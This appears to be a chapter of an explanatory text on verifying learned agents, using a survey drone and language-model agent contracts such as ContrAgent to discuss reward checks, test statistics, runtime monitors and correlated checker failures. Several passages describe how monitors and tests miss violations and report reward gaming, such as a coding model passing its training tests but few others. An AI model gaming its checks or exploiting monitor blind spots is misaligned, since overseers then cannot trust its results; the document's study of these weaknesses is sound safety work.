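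For the survey drone, an obvious property to check is that every step inside N has a negative total reward. Suppose a photograph of B earns 100 and each step inside N loses 5. The model checker would find a counterexample in which the drone photographs B from inside N and earns 95. The designer could fix this by giving no reward for photographs taken inside N.

The corrected reward passes because every step in N has a negative reward, as the property requires, but the best policy may still cross N. In the earlier shortcut example, the drone loses 5 on each of two steps in N and photographs B after leaving it, for a return of about 31, compared with 13 for the lawful route. Because the fault is in the return, finding it requires comparing whole flights, either by calculation or with a tool such as the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient.

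Properties can also pass for the wrong reason. *MoVEMo* was tried on a simulated racing car with a target speed of 100 km/h. One property says that an undamaged car in the centre of a straight road, with a speed error below 10, must have a positive total reward. As printed, the formula also requires the car to be more than 10 km/h too slow. If both conditions refer to the same error, they can never both be true, so the property passes for any reward. This may be a misprint, but the mistake is easy to make, so designers should check that the "if" part of each property can occur.

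The racing reward had six state machines with 21 states in total, and Mallozzi and colleagues say that verification helped them find bugs in it. With this reward, the car needed an average of 146 episodes to learn to complete 20 laps on an empty track, compared with 303 under a standard one-line reward, over 100 training runs. With other cars on the track, it again learned in fewer episodes but was stuck 37% of the time, compared with 30% under the standard reward. The new reward had many more terms than the standard one, so the comparison does not show how much the verification contributed.

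### Random test flights

After training, the designer can fly the drone many times in simulation, with random winds and starting points, and count violations. Suppose the policy breaks the plan on a fraction p of flights, and the flights are independent. The chance that n flights are all clean is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If this is below 5%, then n clean flights are good evidence that the true rate is lower than p. Setting the chance to exactly 5% gives the upper bound:

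p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 300 flights without a violation, the 95% upper confidence bound on the violation rate is 0.99%. Lowering the bound below 0.1% takes about 3,000 violation-free flights. A single violation in 300 flights raises the bound to about 1.6%.

A violation rate of 1% per mission gives a 63% chance of at least one violation over 100 missions. The bound applies only to conditions like those in the tests. If smoke appears in one simulated flight in 100, 300 flights include about three with smoke. If those three have no violations, the bound on the violation rate in smoke is still 63%. If the simulator has no smoke, the tests provide no bound for it.

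Test flights can easily fail to be independent. Suppose the 300 flights use each of ten recorded wind patterns 30 times, and the wind largely determines whether the drone drifts into N. The test then contains about ten independent trials, and the bound is 26%.

Repeated attempts also weaken the result. Suppose the designer retrains the drone after every failed test, but each new policy still violates the plan on 1% of flights. Each policy has about a 5% chance of completing 300 clean flights by luck, so after 14 attempts, the chance that at least one has passed is about 50%. Readers of the final report therefore need to know about the failed attempts as well.

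A related problem arises when an operator checks the results after every run and stops as soon as they look good. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) gives a statistical test for language-model agents that remains valid no matter when the operator stops. The test's false-positive rate was at most 4.7% in the paper's trials. It suits continuous monitoring of a working system better than the formula above, which assumes that the designer chose n in advance.

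### Searching for a failing flight

Some violations need an unusual combination of events, such as a westerly gust just as the drone turns at the corner of N. If this happens in one simulated flight in 10,000, then 300 random flights have only a 3% chance of including it. A directed search can find it much sooner by using the robustness score, which says how close each flight came to a violation:

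1. The designer chooses what the search may vary, such as the strength, direction and timing of a gust, and sets realistic limits.
2. The simulator flies the drone under several settings and computes the robustness score of each flight.
3. An optimiser proposes new settings near those with the lowest scores.
4. The search stops when a score falls below zero or the computing budget runs out.

Suppose a gust at step 40 leaves the drone 12 metres outside N, and one at step 60 leaves it 5 metres outside. The optimiser then tries step 70, which puts the drone a metre inside. With only a pass-or-fail result, the first two flights would have scored the same, and the optimiser would have had no basis for trying a later gust.

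The score can also guide the search poorly. If the drone always lands with little battery to spare, that margin may determine the score no matter how close the drone flies to N. Searching for violations of each rule separately avoids this problem.

A failing flight found by a directed search proves that the violation is possible in the simulator, and the designer can replay the flight to find the cause. It doesn't show how often the violation would occur, because the search targets bad conditions. A search that finds no violation doesn't provide a confidence bound on the rate either. Designers therefore need random flights to estimate the rate and directed searches to find what to fix.

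### Following a flight as it happens

A monitor tracks the plan during the flight with the same kind of automaton that a reward machine uses. At each step it checks which propositions are true, moves to the next state and looks up that state's verdict. The verdict is a final violation if no continuation from that state could satisfy the formula, a final success if every continuation would satisfy it, and open otherwise.

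Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, use this method in ContrAgent, a system that supervises language-model agents. They divide open verdicts according to what the result would be if the run ended now. Applied to three parts of the drone's plan, this gives:

| Event | No B before A: ¬photoB U photoA | B, then a landing: ◇(photoB ∧ ◇touchdown) | Stay out of N: □¬inN |
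|---|---|---|---|
| Take-off | Open, false so far | Open, false so far | Open, true so far |
| Photograph of A | True | Open, false so far | Open, true so far |
| Photograph of B | True | Open, false so far | Open, true so far |
| Landing | True | True | Open, true so far |
| End of run | True | True | True |

The zone rule stays open even after the landing, because the drone might take off again.

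Some rules cannot be confirmed as kept or broken until the mission ends. One example is "whenever the drone finds someone, it eventually reports them". If the drone has found someone and not reported them, it may still do so, and if it has reported everyone, it may find someone else. A monitor that blocks only definite violations would therefore never act on this rule, however long the person waits. With a deadline, such as "report within 60 seconds", the monitor can detect a violation at the 61st second, when the operator may still have time to check what the drone saw.

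With contracts, the result can also depend on when a flight is checked. In ContrAgent, a contract becomes idle once its assumption has failed for good, and a failed assumption takes precedence over a broken guarantee. Suppose the survey drone enters N in calm air, and ten minutes later the wind exceeds the agreed limit. A monitor running during the flight would report the violation at once. Grading the whole flight afterwards would treat the earlier violation as excused, because the assumption did not hold throughout. A drone operator should record the time of each event and excuse only what happened after the assumption failed.

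ContrAgent can also block an action that would make a violation certain. This works well for an agent that calls software tools, because a blocked call, such as one to issue a refund, has no effect. It would work badly for a fast drone close to N, because the monitor, unlike a shield, has no model of how the drone moves.

### Contracts for language-model agents

Contract formats for language-model agents differ in what counts as compliance. *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) requires agents to comply with a given probability and allows some violations if the agent recovers. Xiao and colleagues want a definite verdict on each run. Song's format includes the grading procedure in the contract.

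| Format | Contents | How a run gets its verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Bhardwaj | Preconditions, rules about states, rules about actions, and recovery steps | The share of rules satisfied at each turn, judged by a language model in the experiments |
| Xiao and colleagues | Temporal-logic assumptions and guarantees about tool calls | An automaton, without a language model |
| Song | Context, input, acceptable outcomes, grading procedure and operating limits | Fixed checks and a language model's grades, giving pass, fail or indeterminate |

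Another format, Ye and Tan's *Agent Contracts* (2026), focuses on resources and time. It includes rules that preserve the total budget when one agent delegates work to another.

Bhardwaj separates hard rules from soft ones and defines compliance with three numbers, p, δ and k. The agent must follow every hard rule throughout the session with probability at least p. Also with probability at least p, it must recover within k steps whenever the share of soft rules it satisfies falls below 1 − δ. For the survey drone, staying out of N would be a hard rule and sending position reports on time would be a soft one. The definition limits how long each lapse lasts but not how many there are, so with k = 1, a drone that missed every other report would comply.

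The framework also includes a theorem about drift, a score that combines rule-breaking with changes in the agent's mix of actions. It assumes that drift D follows the equation

dD = (α − γD) dt + σ dW

Here α is the steady push away from the contract, γ is the strength of the corrections, and the last term is random noise. The average settles where the push and the corrections balance, at D = α/γ. If α is 0.02 and γ is 0.1, the average settles at 0.2, and doubling γ halves it to 0.1.

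The theorem is useful only if agents behave as the equation describes, and the experiment gives limited support for that. In 12-turn sessions, the drift of one model, GPT-5.2, stayed near 0.083 for eight turns and then rose to 0.169 by the last turn without settling. Sessions without a contract had no drift score, so the experiment cannot show that the contract reduced drift.

The main experiment tested seven language models as financial advisers, using a contract with 12 rules that a judge model could check. In half the sessions, the adviser received the rules and a monitor asked it to correct soft violations. In the other half, it received neither the rules nor correction requests. Average hard compliance was 97.3% with the contract and 96.1% without it. Soft compliance was lower with the contract, at 82.9% compared with 98.2% without it.

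Bhardwaj interprets this as a gain in transparency, because the contract reveals violations that would otherwise go unnoticed. But Bhardwaj also reports that the same evaluator applied the same rules to both groups. If so, visibility cannot explain the gap. Either the agents with contracts followed the soft rules less well, or the scoring differed between the groups. Neither would be evidence that the contract improved soft compliance.

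A test that removed parts of the contract is also hard to interpret. For each of four models, average drift was identical to three decimal places under all five versions of the contract. Bhardwaj describes the sessions as independent, so chance alone should have produced small differences. Turning off recovery did not change the number of soft violations, but it lowered the overall reliability score by about 0.2 because that score includes recovery.

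Xiao and colleagues evaluated ContrAgent on both blocking actions and grading recorded runs. On four benchmarks, they found it competitive with language-model judges, trained classifiers and other guardrails. Each check was also orders of magnitude faster when it ran alongside the agent. Its verdicts are repeatable, which matters when an operator must explain why a run failed. However, every rule must refer to something software can test, such as which tool the agent called, with what arguments and how often. Software can easily test whether the agent called the camera over site A, but passing that test does not establish that the action achieved anything. The phase labels in the study of programming agents' plans have the same limitation.

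Song's format allows such judgements and includes an "indeterminate" verdict for a grader that cannot reach a conclusion, which counts as a failure for safety rules. Song also requires repeated trials before each release. A safety rule passes only if the agent succeeds in all k trials of a scenario, so a rise in average accuracy cannot hide a new safety failure. The test's strictness depends on k, since five clean trials are still compatible with a failure rate of 45%. Song illustrates the method only with worked cases, so its effect on real agents is unknown.

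### Why a second agent may not be a second check

Operators often have one language model check another's work. Multiplying the two models' failure rates gives the rate at which both fail only if their failures are independent. In that case, a planner and a checker that each fail on 10% of missions would both fail on 1%.

Bhardwaj and colleagues ran 18,000 missions to test whether two agents fail independently. In each mission, one agent handed its work to another, and fixed software scored the results. When both agents used the same model, they failed together on 90% of the missions on which either failed. If each agent failed on 10% of missions, both would fail on about 9.5%, instead of the 1% expected from independent failures. A second agent used as a checker would then catch almost none of the first agent's failures. Using a different model for the second agent weakened the correlation,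 but choosing one from another company made no significant further difference.

With the same correlation, assuming independence makes the estimate too pessimistic for a chain of agents, whereas it is far too optimistic for a backup. If two agents must both succeed, assuming independence gives a success rate of 81% of missions, but the rate is about 89% when their failures mostly coincide.

Bhardwaj and colleagues also calculate a guaranteed minimum reliability from measurements of how often agents succeed together. The calculation doesn't assume independence, which the experiment contradicts. For one four-stage system, adding more of these measurements raised the minimum from 25% to 41%, which is still a conservative figure.

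### Judging the mission as a whole

Rules about individual actions can all pass while the mission fails. EmbodiedIntentBench, introduced earlier, checks whether the information that a simulated drone gathers would fulfil the operator's request. Its contract has four parts:

- **Goals:** which targets to find and what evidence is enough, such as two sightings of the same person separated by a minimum time, or a fresh sighting in a later phase.
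- **Deadlines:** separate limits for analysing each image, completing each phase and delivering the findings.
- **Reporting:** which findings the drone must send, how recent they must be, and how many wrong or duplicate reports the operator will accept.
- **Resources:** limits on energy and communication, including a battery reserve.

The drone loses any image that arrives while it is analysing another. This is why the set-up with 87.5% recall completed only 1 of 16 warehouse missions, while one with lower recall completed 14. Suppose the camera takes an image every half-second and a person is visible in those at 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 seconds. A model that starts on the image at time 0 and takes 1.8 seconds will next analyse the image at 2.0 seconds, after the person has disappeared, so it misses the person even if it is better at recognising people. A model that takes 0.4 seconds analyses all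 three images.

Bhattacharjya and colleagues confirmed that processing time matters by also scoring missions as if the drone lost no images. Overall success rose and two of the strategies swapped ranks, so a test that ignored processing time could have led an operator to choose the worse one. In some other tests, using the contract to decide when to stop analysing images cut the computing task's estimated energy use by up to 28% without reducing mission success.

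Sixteen missions are enough to distinguish a result of 1 success from one of 14, but too few to predict field performance. Even if the missions were independent, 14 successes would be compatible with a true success rate from about 62% to 98%.

The flight paths were also fixed recordings, so every set-up received the same images at the same times. This isolates the effect of computing choices, but the drone could not slow down, turn back or circle for another look. A real drone with the slower model might do any of these and complete more missions. The benchmark leaves out navigation, so a high score does not show that a policy would stay out of zone N.

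### When the reward is also the test

Checks based on a specification don't cover requirements it leaves out. The drone that sweeps repeatedly over the houses can pass 300 random flights and every search for violations, without its monitor reporting a problem, because the specification has no rule about noise.

Even if the specification is complete, a test that reuses the reward's check can miss failures caused by errors in that check. If the drone's software mistakes smoke for site A, the policy may learn to photograph smoke, and a test that uses the same software will then pass every flight. A high score on the training check can be misleading, as it was for the coding model that passed 86% of the tests it trained on but eventually only 12% of the complete set. *MoVEMo* has the same weakness, since one set of state machines both issues the reward and records how the car behaves.

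A shared sensor can have the same effect. If the drone's position estimate is off by 50 metres, the reward, the shield and the monitor may all treat the drone as outside N when it is inside, in which case three separate programs give no more protection than one.

An independent test needs a source of information that played no part in training. A person could inspect a random sample of the photographs without seeing the software's labels, and a ground station could track the drone without using the drone's own position estimate. Someone who did not write the specification could watch a few complete flights and look for anything an operator would object to, which is probably the best chance of noticing the houses. Once the designer starts retraining the drone to pass these tests, the tests become part of training, and the next version needs new ones.
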